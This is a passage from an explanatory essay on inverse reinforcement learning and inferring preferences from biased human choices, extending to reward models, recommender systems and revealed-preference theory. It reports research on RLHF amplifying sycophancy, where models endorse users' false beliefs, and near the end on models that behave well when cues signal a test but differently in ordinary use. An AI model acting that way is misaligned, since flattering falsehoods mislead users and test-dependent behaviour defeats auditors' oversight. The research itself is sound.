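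This is good evidence that the catastrophic cases are not typical, at least in tasks like these. But these tasks limit the harm a bias can do, because the unknown reward is a single number, the position of the pad, and a bias can only shift the estimate left or right. In the gym example, two unknown rewards were enough for the fit to absorb the bias completely and reverse the order of the plans. The team also knew where the pad was when they built their model of the players' mistakes, so they could tell a crash from a landing. An analyst who has only the woman's attendance record can't do the same, because her aim isn't known in advance on any evening.

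## Can the bias be modelled and removed?

An analyst who fits a soft planner to the woman at the gym concludes that she dislikes exercise and enjoys paying the fee. Many researchers blame the choice of planner and think the obvious fix is to use one that includes her impatience, and to infer the impatience and the reward together. Psychologists have measured many biases in experiments, so the analyst doesn't have to guess the planner's form.

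The planner may not need to be exact either. Suppose the analyst knows that she gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), but doesn't know k, which sets how steeply she discounts. The analyst also knows that she expects to follow her plans, and that joining costs her 1 and gives her nothing by itself. Her choices then imply that a visit and its benefit are together worth

7 + 4k + 3/k

The true k is 1, which gives the correct value of +14. An analyst who assumes 0.5 gets +15, one who assumes 2 gets +16.5, and no value of k gives less than 13.9. An analyst who assumes k = 1 but wrongly believes that she foresees her own absences gets +47. That is far too high, but it correctly shows that she would gain from going, whereas the soft planner gave −1.

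As before, this works only because the analyst knows what the fee costs her. Every method of removing a bias requires equivalent knowledge.

### Inferring the bias and the preference together

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a planner with two kinds of error, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. Their agent chooses by the softmax rule, and for an agent with accurate beliefs the expected utility of action a in state s, at a delay of d steps, is

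EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

Naive and sophisticated agents differ only in how they predict the next action a′. A naive agent uses a delay of d + 1, and a sophisticated agent uses zero, the delay that will actually apply. The unknowns are the utilities, the agent's beliefs, its type, k and the amount of noise. Evans and colleagues gave each unknown a uniform prior within fixed limits and used Bayes' rule to find which combinations best explained a few actions.

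The examples take place in a small grid of streets with restaurants. Alice takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café, but stops at a doughnut shop on the way and eats there instead. Another branch of the same doughnut chain was closer to her starting point, so her walk was inefficient whichever place she preferred. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop, and reaches the café. Each restaurant gives one utility on arrival and another a step later, so a doughnut can be tempting from nearby even if it is worth less in total than the vegetarian meal.

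If Alice knows the streets, the method finds two explanations for her walk. Either her choices are very noisy, or she is naive and values the café more than the doughnut, but not by enough to resist the doughnut when she is at the shop's door. In another example, an agent goes to the doughnut shop twice and takes Beth's detour to the café once. The method gives a probability of 0.59 that this agent prefers the café. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts and has to treat the detour as noise.

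Evans and colleagues designed these walks and compared the method's conclusions with those of human judges. In the first experiment, 120 people rated explanations for Alice's or Beth's walk, after learning that the walker knew the area and seeing two earlier trips to the café. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding it highest for Beth. In the experiment with three walks, 54% of 50 people thought that the agent preferred the café. The reported margin of 7 percentage points includes an even split, so this is weak evidence that people infer a preference for the café despite the doughnut visits, but it does suggest that many of them weren't just counting visits.

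A single walk often left several explanations open. Without information about the walker's knowledge or past choices, 31 judges explained Alice's walk in their own words and 40 explained Beth's. Alice may not have known about the nearer branch, or may have liked the second one better. Beth may have been heading for a noodle shop and found it closed. The three most plausible kinds of explanation were the same under the method as among the judges, with false beliefs and simple preferences above time inconsistency. An analyst who uses the full range of probabilities can see that several explanations remain possible, which a single best-fitting reward would hide.

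The method can separate bias from preference because it assigns utilities to restaurants but not to streets. If Beth could also enjoy a particular street, her detour would count as a taste for the longer route, an explanation that the first group of judges considered. The method also defines a preference as what the agent would want without discounting. The discount curve comes from psychology and economics, but the modellers decided to treat its effects as a bias. They also chose the prior. If very noisy agents are less likely from the start, the probability that the third agent prefers the café rises above 0.59.

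Evans and colleagues used human judges because people are good at inferring preferences in familiar situations. But the judges probably share the modellers' assumptions about temptation, so their agreement with the method shows only that it interprets behaviour as people do, whether or not that interpretation is right. The paper lists finding another standard of comparison as a priority.

### Learning the planner from examples

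An analyst who chooses a bias in advance may choose the wrong one. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, wrongly expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An analyst who assumed hyperbolic discounting instead of this misjudgement might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and a machine built on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

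Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead. They trained a neural network to produce a policy from a map and a reward function. The same training method can fit the planner to behaviour when the rewards are given, or fit the rewards when the planner is given. Because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out learning both without further assumptions, Shah and colleagues assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. They also assumed either that the analyst knows the demonstrator's reward in some tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal. In the second case, they trained the network to copy a simulated optimal agent before adjusting the planner and rewards together.

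All twelve demonstrators were simulated. Six planned in different ways: optimally, with naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounting, short-sightedly, or with too much or too little confidence that their moves would succeed. The other six planned in the same ways but chose their moves with softmax noise. Each method had 8,000 demonstrations in random 14-by-14 mazes, where seven squares carried a reward or penalty. The version with known rewards was given the rewards for 7,000 of the demonstrations.

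The table shows the true reward an optimal planner would collect by following the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. The last column shows how often each method predicted the naive demonstrator's actions after the maze walls had moved.

| Method | True reward, all twelve (%) | True reward, naive demonstrator (%) | Actions predicted, naive demonstrator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal choice | 67.0 | 86.4 | 60.1 |
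| Network that assumes softmax noise | 79.7 | 74.4 | 59.4 |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 89.5 | 91.1 | 58.6 |
| Learned planner, starting near optimal | 86.4 | 87.5 | 61.8 |
| Learned planner, no such start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 71.1 |
| Exact soft planner, no network | 71.9 | 96.1 | 24.9 |

Learning the planner gained an average of 7 to 10 percentage points over assuming softmax noise. Shah and colleagues still call their findings mixed, because the network was an imprecise planner. With the optimal demonstrator, an exact planner reached 98.1%, while the planner learned with some known rewards reached 86.9%. They conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. That is true of the demonstrators without noise, but with the noisy version of the optimal demonstrator, the exact planner reached only 8.7% and the learned one 91.4%.

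The planner that did not start near optimal predicted the naive demonstrator's actions better than any other method, even in mazes it had not been trained on, yet the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. They scored 2.6% for all twelve demonstrators, so they seem to have contained no information about which demonstrator produced the data. An analyst who chose the method with the most accurate predictions would have chosen this one. The same behaviour led to useful rewards only when the analyst added an assumption about how good the demonstrator was, as the theorem would suggest.

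That assumption comes from the ordinary belief that people act fairly sensibly to achieve their goals. The assumption of a constant planner is harder to defend. Shah and colleagues call it very strong, because people probably have different biases in different tasks. The rewards are known in a game where the experimenter sets the goal. For the woman at the gym, the analyst would need other decisions in which her aims were already clear and she was impatient in the same way.

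### Why a bias can reveal a preference

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, asked how much an analyst could gain from a perfect model of a bias. They simulated biases by changing one part of Bellman's equation at a time. For example, changing the transition probabilities produces an optimist or someone who overestimates their control over events, and changing the discount factor produces someone short-sighted. The first tests used 20 random environments with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The analyst knew the bias and applied Bayes' rule exactly to up to 30 recorded steps.

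Chan and colleagues found that every bias except one based on loss aversion had at least one strength at which the biased demonstrator revealed more about the reward than an optimal one, although they had expected optimal demonstrators to be the most informative. Behaviour is informative only if different rewards lead to different behaviour. A driver who always takes the faster road does so whether it saves one minute or twenty, but one who chooses by the softmax rule takes it more often the more time it saves. An observer can therefore infer the size of the saving from the softmax driver's choices.

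They measure this by the mutual information between the reward and the policy, which is how much knowing the policy reduces uncertainty about the reward. For a family of problems with one state and two actions, they prove that a softmax policy can identify the reward completely, however many candidate rewards there are, while an optimal policy gives no information about it.

A simulated car merging into traffic gives a more realistic example. The analyst had to choose among four possible rewards, and a guess with no data has a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, it merged between two other cars under every reward, and the analyst's log loss was still 1.383. When the driver planned three steps ahead, it went off the road to overtake if its preference for speed was strong enough. The log loss fell to 0.690, about what it would be if the analyst had narrowed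 the four candidates to two.

A wrong model of the bias can badly distort the inferred reward. When Chan and colleagues assumed softmax noise for demonstrators with other biases, their inferences were sometimes worse than if they had ignored the behaviour altogether. For instance, a short-sighted walker heads for a small reward nearby because he doesn't plan far enough ahead to consider a larger one. An analyst who assumes only noise concludes that the distant reward can't be much better.

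Approximate models often did much better. In many cases, a model with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength was enough, as in the gym calculation. The analyst could also confuse two forms of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a fixed planning horizon, and still do better than if they had assumed softmax noise.

These results seem to conflict with Skalse and Abate's theorem that a correct model of hyperbolic discounting leaves the reward too ambiguous to find the best policy, because the two analyses allow different rewards. Skalse and Abate allow every reward function, and prove that the policy of a naive or sophisticated agent leaves one number per state undetermined, as a soft planner's policy does. Chan and colleagues used random environments in which only three of the ten states had rewards, each with four possible values. Like knowing the fee, this restriction removes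 most of the ambiguity before the analyst observes any behaviour.

Chan and colleagues chose simulation because real people have a mixture of biases and nobody knows their true rewards, so there is nothing to check an estimate against. Researchers could ask people what they want, but would then have to assume which biases affect the answers.

### Models fitted to real people

Other researchers have fitted models of bias to real people, mostly to predict what they will do.

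Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, start from the fact that people repeat themselves. Someone who wants to get to work quickly takes route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. With the reward fixed, the softmax rule treats each day as a new choice and still predicts route B on the fifth. Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential rule to whole policies instead:

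p(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π))

Here J(π) is the expected total discounted reward of policy π, and β is the inverse temperature. Each observed action then changes the probabilities of the policies, so after four days on route A, route A is the likely choice on the fifth.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the method with records of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. Within an episode of less than three minutes, it predicted players' actions far better than the softmax rule did, and about as well as a model trained by imitation on much more human data. The method can separate habit from preference because the reward is known from the rules of the game. They hope the same model will make inferred rewards more accurate, but their experiments use a known reward.

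Assuming that people pick a policy and keep to it might well help with harmless habits. Suppose a driver has two equally good roads and takes the same one for 100 days. Under the softmax rule, an indifferent driver would do this about once in 10³⁰ records, so the analyst infers a strong preference. If the driver instead picks a policy and keeps to it, the 100 identical days may reflect only a habit. Harmful habits are harder to handle because the method also assumes that people are close to optimal. Laidlaw and Dragan warn that it may fail for someone who is far from optimal, as the woman at the gym is.

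Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, fitted both a reward and a bias to the recorded choices of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. Their version of adversarial IRL trains several policies on one shared reward, and each policy adds up that reward over a different number of steps. These horizons range from 2 to 10 steps at the road crossing and from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds on the highway. Another network estimates how much weight to give each policy in each situation. The assumptions that foresight is limited and varies by situation come from psychology experiments in which people planned only a few steps ahead, and fewer in some situations than in others.

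In episodes kept back for testing, the model's most probable action matched the person's 64.7% of the time at the crossing and 71.8% on the highway, against 54.9% and 62.9% for standard adversarial IRL. Behavioural cloning, which has no reward, did better than both, with 68.9% at the crossing and 79.4% on the highway.

The corrected planner made much less difference to the reward. Its rewards correlated with those of the standard method at about 0.75 for the crossing and 0.86 for the highway. Rewards from two runs of the new method with different random starting points correlated at about 0.80 and 0.87, so switching methods changed the reward little more than running the same method again. Short foresight may not distort the reward much in these tasks, or both methods may make a similar mistake. The study measures success by imitation, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

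Independent measurements of a bias could help. In the crossing task, people with higher anxiety scores showed less variation in their inferred foresight, with a correlation of −0.30. After controlling for how well people had played, the correlation was −0.23 and no longer statistically significant, so the evidence that the model measures a real trait is still weak.

In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) estimate biases in a driver's attention to nearby objects from the driver's actions. They demonstrate the method on artificial agents in real driving scenarios from a public Waymo dataset.

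### Errors that fade and errors that differ

Some methods avoid describing a bias and make an assumption about the pattern of errors instead. One assumption is that errors fade with experience, as they might for someone who is still finding out which films they like. The theoretical study *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* covers a learner who chooses by the softmax rule according to a current estimate of the reward. The observer's own estimate is simply

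λ ln p(a)

minus its average over all actions, where p(a) is how often the learner has chosen action a so far. This is the smoker's trivial reward with a different constant. It approaches the true reward here because the study assumes that the learner's estimate does. If the learner's total error grows like the square root of the number of choices, the observer's average error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over that square root, provided no action becomes too rare.

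This assumption is plausible for films, because viewers learn from films they don't enjoy. But it treats early choices as possible mistakes and settled choices as preferences, so a bias that doesn't fade, such as the gym member's, becomes part of the inferred reward.

Another possibility is that different people make different errors. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, have the analyst state in advance how far each demonstrator k may fall short of the best behaviour. A reward r remains possible only if

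max over ρ of r·ρ − r·ρ_k ≤ ε_k

where ρ_k is the demonstrator's occupancy measure, the maximum is over all behaviour possible in the environment, and ε_k is the allowed shortfall. The method keeps the rewards that satisfy this condition for every demonstrator. Among these, it picks the one that makes the demonstrators look best in comparison with a baseline policy that the analyst considers much worse, such as choosing at random.

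A test of this method used a simulated grid with 20 shortcuts and up to 20 demonstrators, each of whom knew one shortcut. It measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short under the fitted reward, so zero would be ideal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the method's shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. Because maximum-entropy IRL attributed the missed shortcuts to preference, its shortfall hardly changed, from 0.564 to 0.550.

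In a second test, five artificial demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools, and a language model learned to score answers from their examples. It scored a correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% when it was trained with maximum-entropy IRL.

In both tests, one demonstrator's knowledge made up for another's ignorance. But ten impatient gym members with the same record and the same allowed shortfall would all rule out the same rewards, so the other nine would add nothing. The method also rejects the true reward if the allowed shortfall is too small, and excludes hardly any reward if it is too large. Where the bounds are unknown, the paper suggests starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on separate data. That check requires a measure of good performance, which must come from a source other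 than the demonstrators' choices.

### Whether the impossibility results still apply

None of these methods contradicts Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because each excludes most planners or rewards before the analysis begins. Their successes show that people can supply the assumptions the theorem makes necessary, and that these assumptions are sometimes mild. Few people would object to assuming that a gym fee is a cost, but it is much more demanding to assume that someone has the same bias in every task.

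Data can also support one model of a bias over another. In the earlier two-gym example, no soft planner could match the woman's choices at both gyms, but a naive hyperbolic planner can. An analyst who started with both models would have good reason to prefer the hyperbolic one. But her choices still wouldn't rule out the other explanation, that she overestimates how much she will enjoy exercise.

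Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a similar limit for someone who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results. Suppose one restaurant serves a good meal 90% of the time and another 50%, and a diner registers only two thirds of the good meals as good. This diner will behave exactly like an accurate diner with the same starting beliefs whose restaurants serve good meals 60% and 33% of the time. The choices alone give no evidence about which diner it is, however long an observer watches.

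This is less damaging than it sounds. If the diner registers a good meal as good with probability u and a bad meal as good with probability v, a restaurant with a true success rate of μ appears to have a rate of

v + (u − v)μ

As long as u is greater than v, the better restaurant still looks better, so the observer can often tell which restaurant is better for the diner even though they can't tell whether the diner is biased. If v is greater than u, the order reverses, as it does for the anti-rational smoker. To exclude that case, the observer has to assume that people are more likely to recognise a good meal than to mistake a bad one for good.

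Intervening can reveal some biases that watching can't. Suppose the diner has confirmation bias, discounting evidence against a belief they already hold. Biechy and colleagues show that an observer could test for this by arranging a long run of bad meals at the diner's favourite restaurant. An accurate diner eventually leaves, while a biased diner who was confident enough at the start is likely to stay. A long enough run makes the chance of confusing the two as small as the observer wants. The test can fail for a bias that doesn't depend on beliefs. The diner who overlooks a third of good meals still recognises every bad one, and so leaves as an accurate diner would.

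The proof compares only these two kinds of diner. Someone who eats there because the owner is a friend would also keep going back despite the bad meals, and the observer would classify that loyalty as a bias.

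## Evidence from systems trained on people's choices

An observer who sees only a diner's choices can mistake loyalty for a bias, but could correct the mistake with other evidence of what the diner wants. Researchers have such evidence for some large systems that learn from people's choices. It may be the right answer to a factual question, a survey of users, or the reward that developers used in training.

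### Reward models as one-step IRL

Developers of chatbots often show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They then fit a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a score, to these choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

P(y₁ over y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / (exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂)))

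This is the softmax policy with two actions, λ = 1 and no later rewards. Fitting it by maximum likelihood is therefore single-step maximum-entropy IRL.

The exponential rule appears again when developers train the language model on the fitted reward. They reward high scores but penalise departures from the original, or base, model. As Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain, the ideal result is

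π(y) ∝ π_base(y) exp(βr(y))

where β sets how strongly the training pursues reward. A large β can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit in the model. Suppose a user states a false belief, and 60% of raters prefer an answer that agrees with it to one that corrects it. The agreeing answer then has a reward ln 1.5 = 0.41 higher. If the base model agrees 30% of the time, the trained model agrees 39% of the time at β = 1 and 76% at β = 5.

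Shapira and colleagues prove that, if the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters exactly, agreement receives a higher average reward when the average log-odds of preferring it are positive. With weak training, this makes the model agree more often. The average can differ from the majority view. If 55% of raters prefer an agreeing answer to each of nine weak corrections, but 99% prefer a tenth, excellent correction to the agreeing answer, the average log-odds are −0.28. The fitted reward then favours correction on average, although most raters prefer agreement in nine of the ten comparisons.

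### Which habits reach the reward

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to trace it to raters. The team had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers for 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and used the labels to predict which answer the rater had preferred. The labels correctly predicted the preference in 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model did. No single feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, but matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

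However, the finding does not show how much of this preference was a bias, because agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. To separate the cases, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable of the two minus how often it was the less agreeable.

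| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma's team used, much of the preference for agreement seems appropriate. In Chatbot Arena, people clearly preferred answers that endorsed their invalid moral claims. The choices in HH-RLHF came from crowdworkers paid to judge answers as if they had written the prompts, those in Chatbot Arena from real users' votes, and those in Community Alignment from raters recruited in five countries to study differences in values. Reward models fitted to the three datasets could therefore treat agreement differently, and a developer can't tell from the choices which treatment is right.

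The second measure is the language model's judgement of whether the agreement was appropriate. In a check on 299 answers, it matched the majority view of three of the researchers 92% of the time. It is probably more trustworthy than the raters' choices for factual claims, but this is less clear for moral claims, because calling a moral claim invalid already takes a position on what people ought to think.

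Factual questions with known answers avoid this difficulty. Shapira and colleagues added a user's wrong suggestion, or doubt about a previous answer, to such questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. On 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Someone who asks a factual question usually wants the truth, so the correct answer is a better guide to what they want than the score is.

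A reward model can also learn preferences that its raters don't have. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by rewriting answers to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness) while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the reward models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases on average. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time. On average, the exaggerated features had a correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's.

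In the training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, raters chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. A plausible explanation is that jargon often accompanies expertise in ordinary answers, so the reward model attributes some of the value of expertise to jargon. Travel time and traffic lights are confounded in the same way in the commute example. By contrast, the reward models favoured sycophancy about as often as people did.

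The study's second measure also uses human choices, but in comparisons designed to isolate each feature. This makes it better evidence of whether people like jargon for its own sake. But it can't reveal a bias that affects raters in both settings, as a weakness for flattery might.

### Corrections that move the bias

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes that developers could avoid situations in which raters are badly biased, or invert a model of the raters' behaviour, as Evans and Shah did in their experiments. Most corrections in use are simpler than inverting a model.

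Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the exaggerated answer always counted as worse. This modestly reduced disagreement with people, from 39.4% to 32.5%. Shapira and colleagues instead derive a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs, the smallest change to ordinary training that keeps agreement from rising above the base model's level. For the rater example above, the penalty is 0.41, which exactly cancels the fitted preference. They leave testing the penalty experimentally to future work. To apply it, a developer needs to know which beliefs are false and detect when an answer endorses them, so the standard comes from outside the raters' choices.

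Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty for long answers. The answers became shorter, but they expressed more confidence and were less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

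A developer would not notice this by testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a set can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere, even if the tester knows every answer's true reward. The developer has to train a model on the corrected reward and check its answers for several biases at once. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none had been reported with enough evidence to show that it worked.

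### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies choose posts for each user by predicting what that user will do. In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets using predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. Like maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, this ranking relies on the assumption that people do more of what they want, though it doesn't fit a reward by maximum entropy.

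In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption with 806 American users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each user and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked, for each tweet, whether the user wanted to see others like it.

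Users rated the tweets chosen by the ranking slightly higher than those in the chronological set (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they rated its political tweets lower than the political tweets in the chronological set (by 0.18). The ranking also selected tweets that expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other political side (by 0.24). According to Twitter's own experiments, people spend more time on the site with this ranking than with the chronological one. So engagement was a weak guide to what people said they wanted, and a misleading one for political tweets.

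Survey participants considered each tweet, so their answers are probably closer to sense (b), what they would endorse on reflection. But their answers had no consequences for them, and they may have described the reader they would like to be. Tiredness may also have affected their ratings, since each person rated about twenty tweets in a row. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

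The survey is a poor guide to what people ought to want (sense (c)). When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by stated preference, users saw less hostility, mainly because they saw fewer attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

### Two selves and a bowl of crisps

People may spend longer on something they don't want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the problem of working out what they want to that of a host whose guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach.

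Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a long-run self. The long-run self gains an average value v from each item it is interested in, and gives up W, the value of doing something else. After each item, its interest continues with probability q, so it wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. When its interest ends, the impulsive self may keep scrolling, with probability p after each item. This adds an average of p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs W and gives the long-run self nothing. The expected session length T and the value S to the long-run self are therefore

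T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The long-run self foresees all this and visits only if S is not negative. With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give:

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Value to the long-run self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pull on impulse | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Some pull | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Strong pull | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Strongest pull before the user quits | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
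| More lasting interest, no pull | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The last two rows have the same average session length, but one kind of content is worth 10 to the user and the other is worth nothing. A platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only p, the setting with the most engagement always leaves the user with zero value. A slightly stronger pull would make the user quit altogether, even if engagement had risen until then.

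The company could also look at whether people choose to visit, which the long-run self decides, much as it decides whether to join a gym. That choice carries some information that session length lacks, but it shows only that a visit is worth at least as much as staying away, not how much it is worth. The company also can't safely remove everything that appeals to impulse, because some of that content appeals to the long-run self too.

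Kleinberg and colleagues choose to treat the long-run self's preferences as the user's actual ones. That is reasonable for crisps, but it is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. The model doesn't establish which self deserves more trust, and the engagement data don't support this assumption over the alternative.

### Recovering a language model's training reward

When researchers study an AI system instead of a person, they can compare the inferred reward with the one used in training. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to produce less toxic text. They then tried to infer the training reward from the models' outputs. They used a maximum-margin method like Abbeel and Ng's, not maximum-entropy IRL.

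The researchers tested the inferred rewards by using them to classify sentences already labelled as toxic or non-toxic. Accuracy was 84% for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger. But the method had learned from pairs in which the preferred text was non-toxic and the other was toxic, so the researchers had already supplied the aim it was supposed to discover. Eight of the rewards inferred for the smaller model classified sentences about equally well, yet some mainly penalised toxic text while others mainly rewarded non-toxic text.

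They also trained new models on the inferred rewards. On one benchmark, the original training had reduced the small model's rate of toxic output from 12.4% to 6.7%, and training on the inferred reward reduced it to 6.2%. For the larger model, the original training had reduced the rate only from 23.7% to 22.2%, so the 22.3% achieved with the inferred reward is weak evidence of recovery.

Maximum-entropy IRL has had a better test. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, compared a language model's answers before and after training on a known reward model. If training reaches its ideal result, the formula for the trained model gives

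r(y) = (1/β) ln(π_trained(y)/π_base(y)) + a constant for each prompt

This resembles the smoker's trivial reward, but the formula is justified here because the developers trained the model, unlike the smoker, to follow the exponential rule. To avoid computing the probabilities directly, the team trained a network to identify which of five answers came from the trained model, and used the network's scores as the reward.

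Across five known reward models, the inferred rewards had an average rank correlation of 0.865 with the true ones. The inferred and true rewards scored the same answer higher in 85.8% of pairs. GPT-4 preferred the answers of new models trained on the inferred rewards to the original models' answers in 48% of comparisons on average, close to the 50% expected if they were equally good. This is good evidence that the estimator can recover a reward when its behavioural model is approximately true.

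The training reward is a more reliable record of what developers rewarded than the outputs are, but it doesn't record what developers or their users wanted. If it gives padded answers higher scores, a perfect reconstruction of it will too. Beigi and colleagues therefore split the inferred reward into features and looked for those responsible for high scores on bad answers. This required examples that people had already identified as bad, typically 100 to 500.

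*Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) warns that close agreement on one set of prompts may also not hold under new conditions. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) estimates a probability distribution over rewards, as Evans and colleagues did, to show how many explanations remain possible. The width of that distribution also depends on the assumed prior and choice rule.

### When behaviour depends on the test

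All these reconstructions assume that a model behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examines what happens if a model's behaviour depends on signs of a test, such as the style of the prompts. Two models can then behave identically in every test but differently in ordinary use, so no analysis of the test results can tell them apart.

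This can happen without either model being deceptive. Each may have learned a pattern that is more common in tests. To show that such a model is possible, Santos-Grueiro used ordinary fine-tuning to make a small language model comply perfectly when the prompt explicitly indicated an evaluation, but not reliably when the prompt only implied one.

In IRL, any cue that distinguishes a test from ordinary use is part of the state. An assistant might endorse users' false beliefs 5% of the time in tests and 60% of the time in ordinary use. If its base model was equally likely to endorse or correct them, and β = 1, an auditor who sees only the tests will infer a reward of −2.94 for endorsing a false belief relative to correcting it. Records of ordinary use would give +0.41. More tests would make the auditor more confident in the −2.94 estimate. Adding the cue to the state description wouldn't help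 either, because the auditor would have no data from states without the cue.

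## Is there a standard behind the behaviour to find?

An auditor who infers the wrong reward from a language model's test results could in principle check it against the developers' records, but nobody keeps such records for a person. The woman with the gym membership wants to exercise on the day she joins and to stay in when the evening comes. There may be no further fact about which of these she really wants, though every method for removing a bias assumes there is.

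Economists and philosophers have argued for decades about whether there is a standard behind behaviour, mostly in terms of welfare. Their dispute is mainly about sense (b), what she would endorse on reflection. Sense (c), what she ought to do, raises a different problem, which would remain even if she never changed her mind.

### Choice as a measure of welfare

Paul Samuelson's 1938 theory of revealed preference infers people's preferences from their choices, without reference to what they have in mind. Someone who picks x when y is also available reveals a preference for x over y. If all their choices are consistent, an economist can represent them with a utility function. Maximum-entropy IRL is a noisy version of this theory, in which the option people choose more often is the one they prefer, taking its later consequences into account.

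In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) objected that economists who define preference and interest in this way make people selfish by definition, since whatever they choose counts as serving their own interests. The definition excludes what Sen calls commitment, such as acting from duty even when it leaves one worse off. Suppose the woman regularly gives up an evening to check on her father. The fit gives those visits a high reward whether she enjoys them or goes from duty and is worse off for it. The reward predicts her visits equally well in both cases, but it measures her welfare only if she enjoys them.

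Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, argue that choices alone can't reveal welfare even if people are perfectly rational, because well-being may depend on the options that people turn down. Someone with sweets and apples in the house eats the sweets, but would be happier with only apples because she would have nothing to resist. She never throws the sweets away, because admitting that she can't resist them would hurt more than the temptation does. Someone who just likes sweets would make the same choices, but a helper who removed the sweets would harm that person and benefit her.

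### Keeping the choices that agree

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, accept that a utility function only restates a person's choices, so it can't show which of two conflicting choices is right. The matching view in inverse reinforcement learning is that a fitted reward re-describes behaviour. Bernheim and Rangel still judge welfare, using a standard built from the choices that don't conflict. They argue that choices deserve respect because they are the person's own, whether or not a hidden aim lies behind them.

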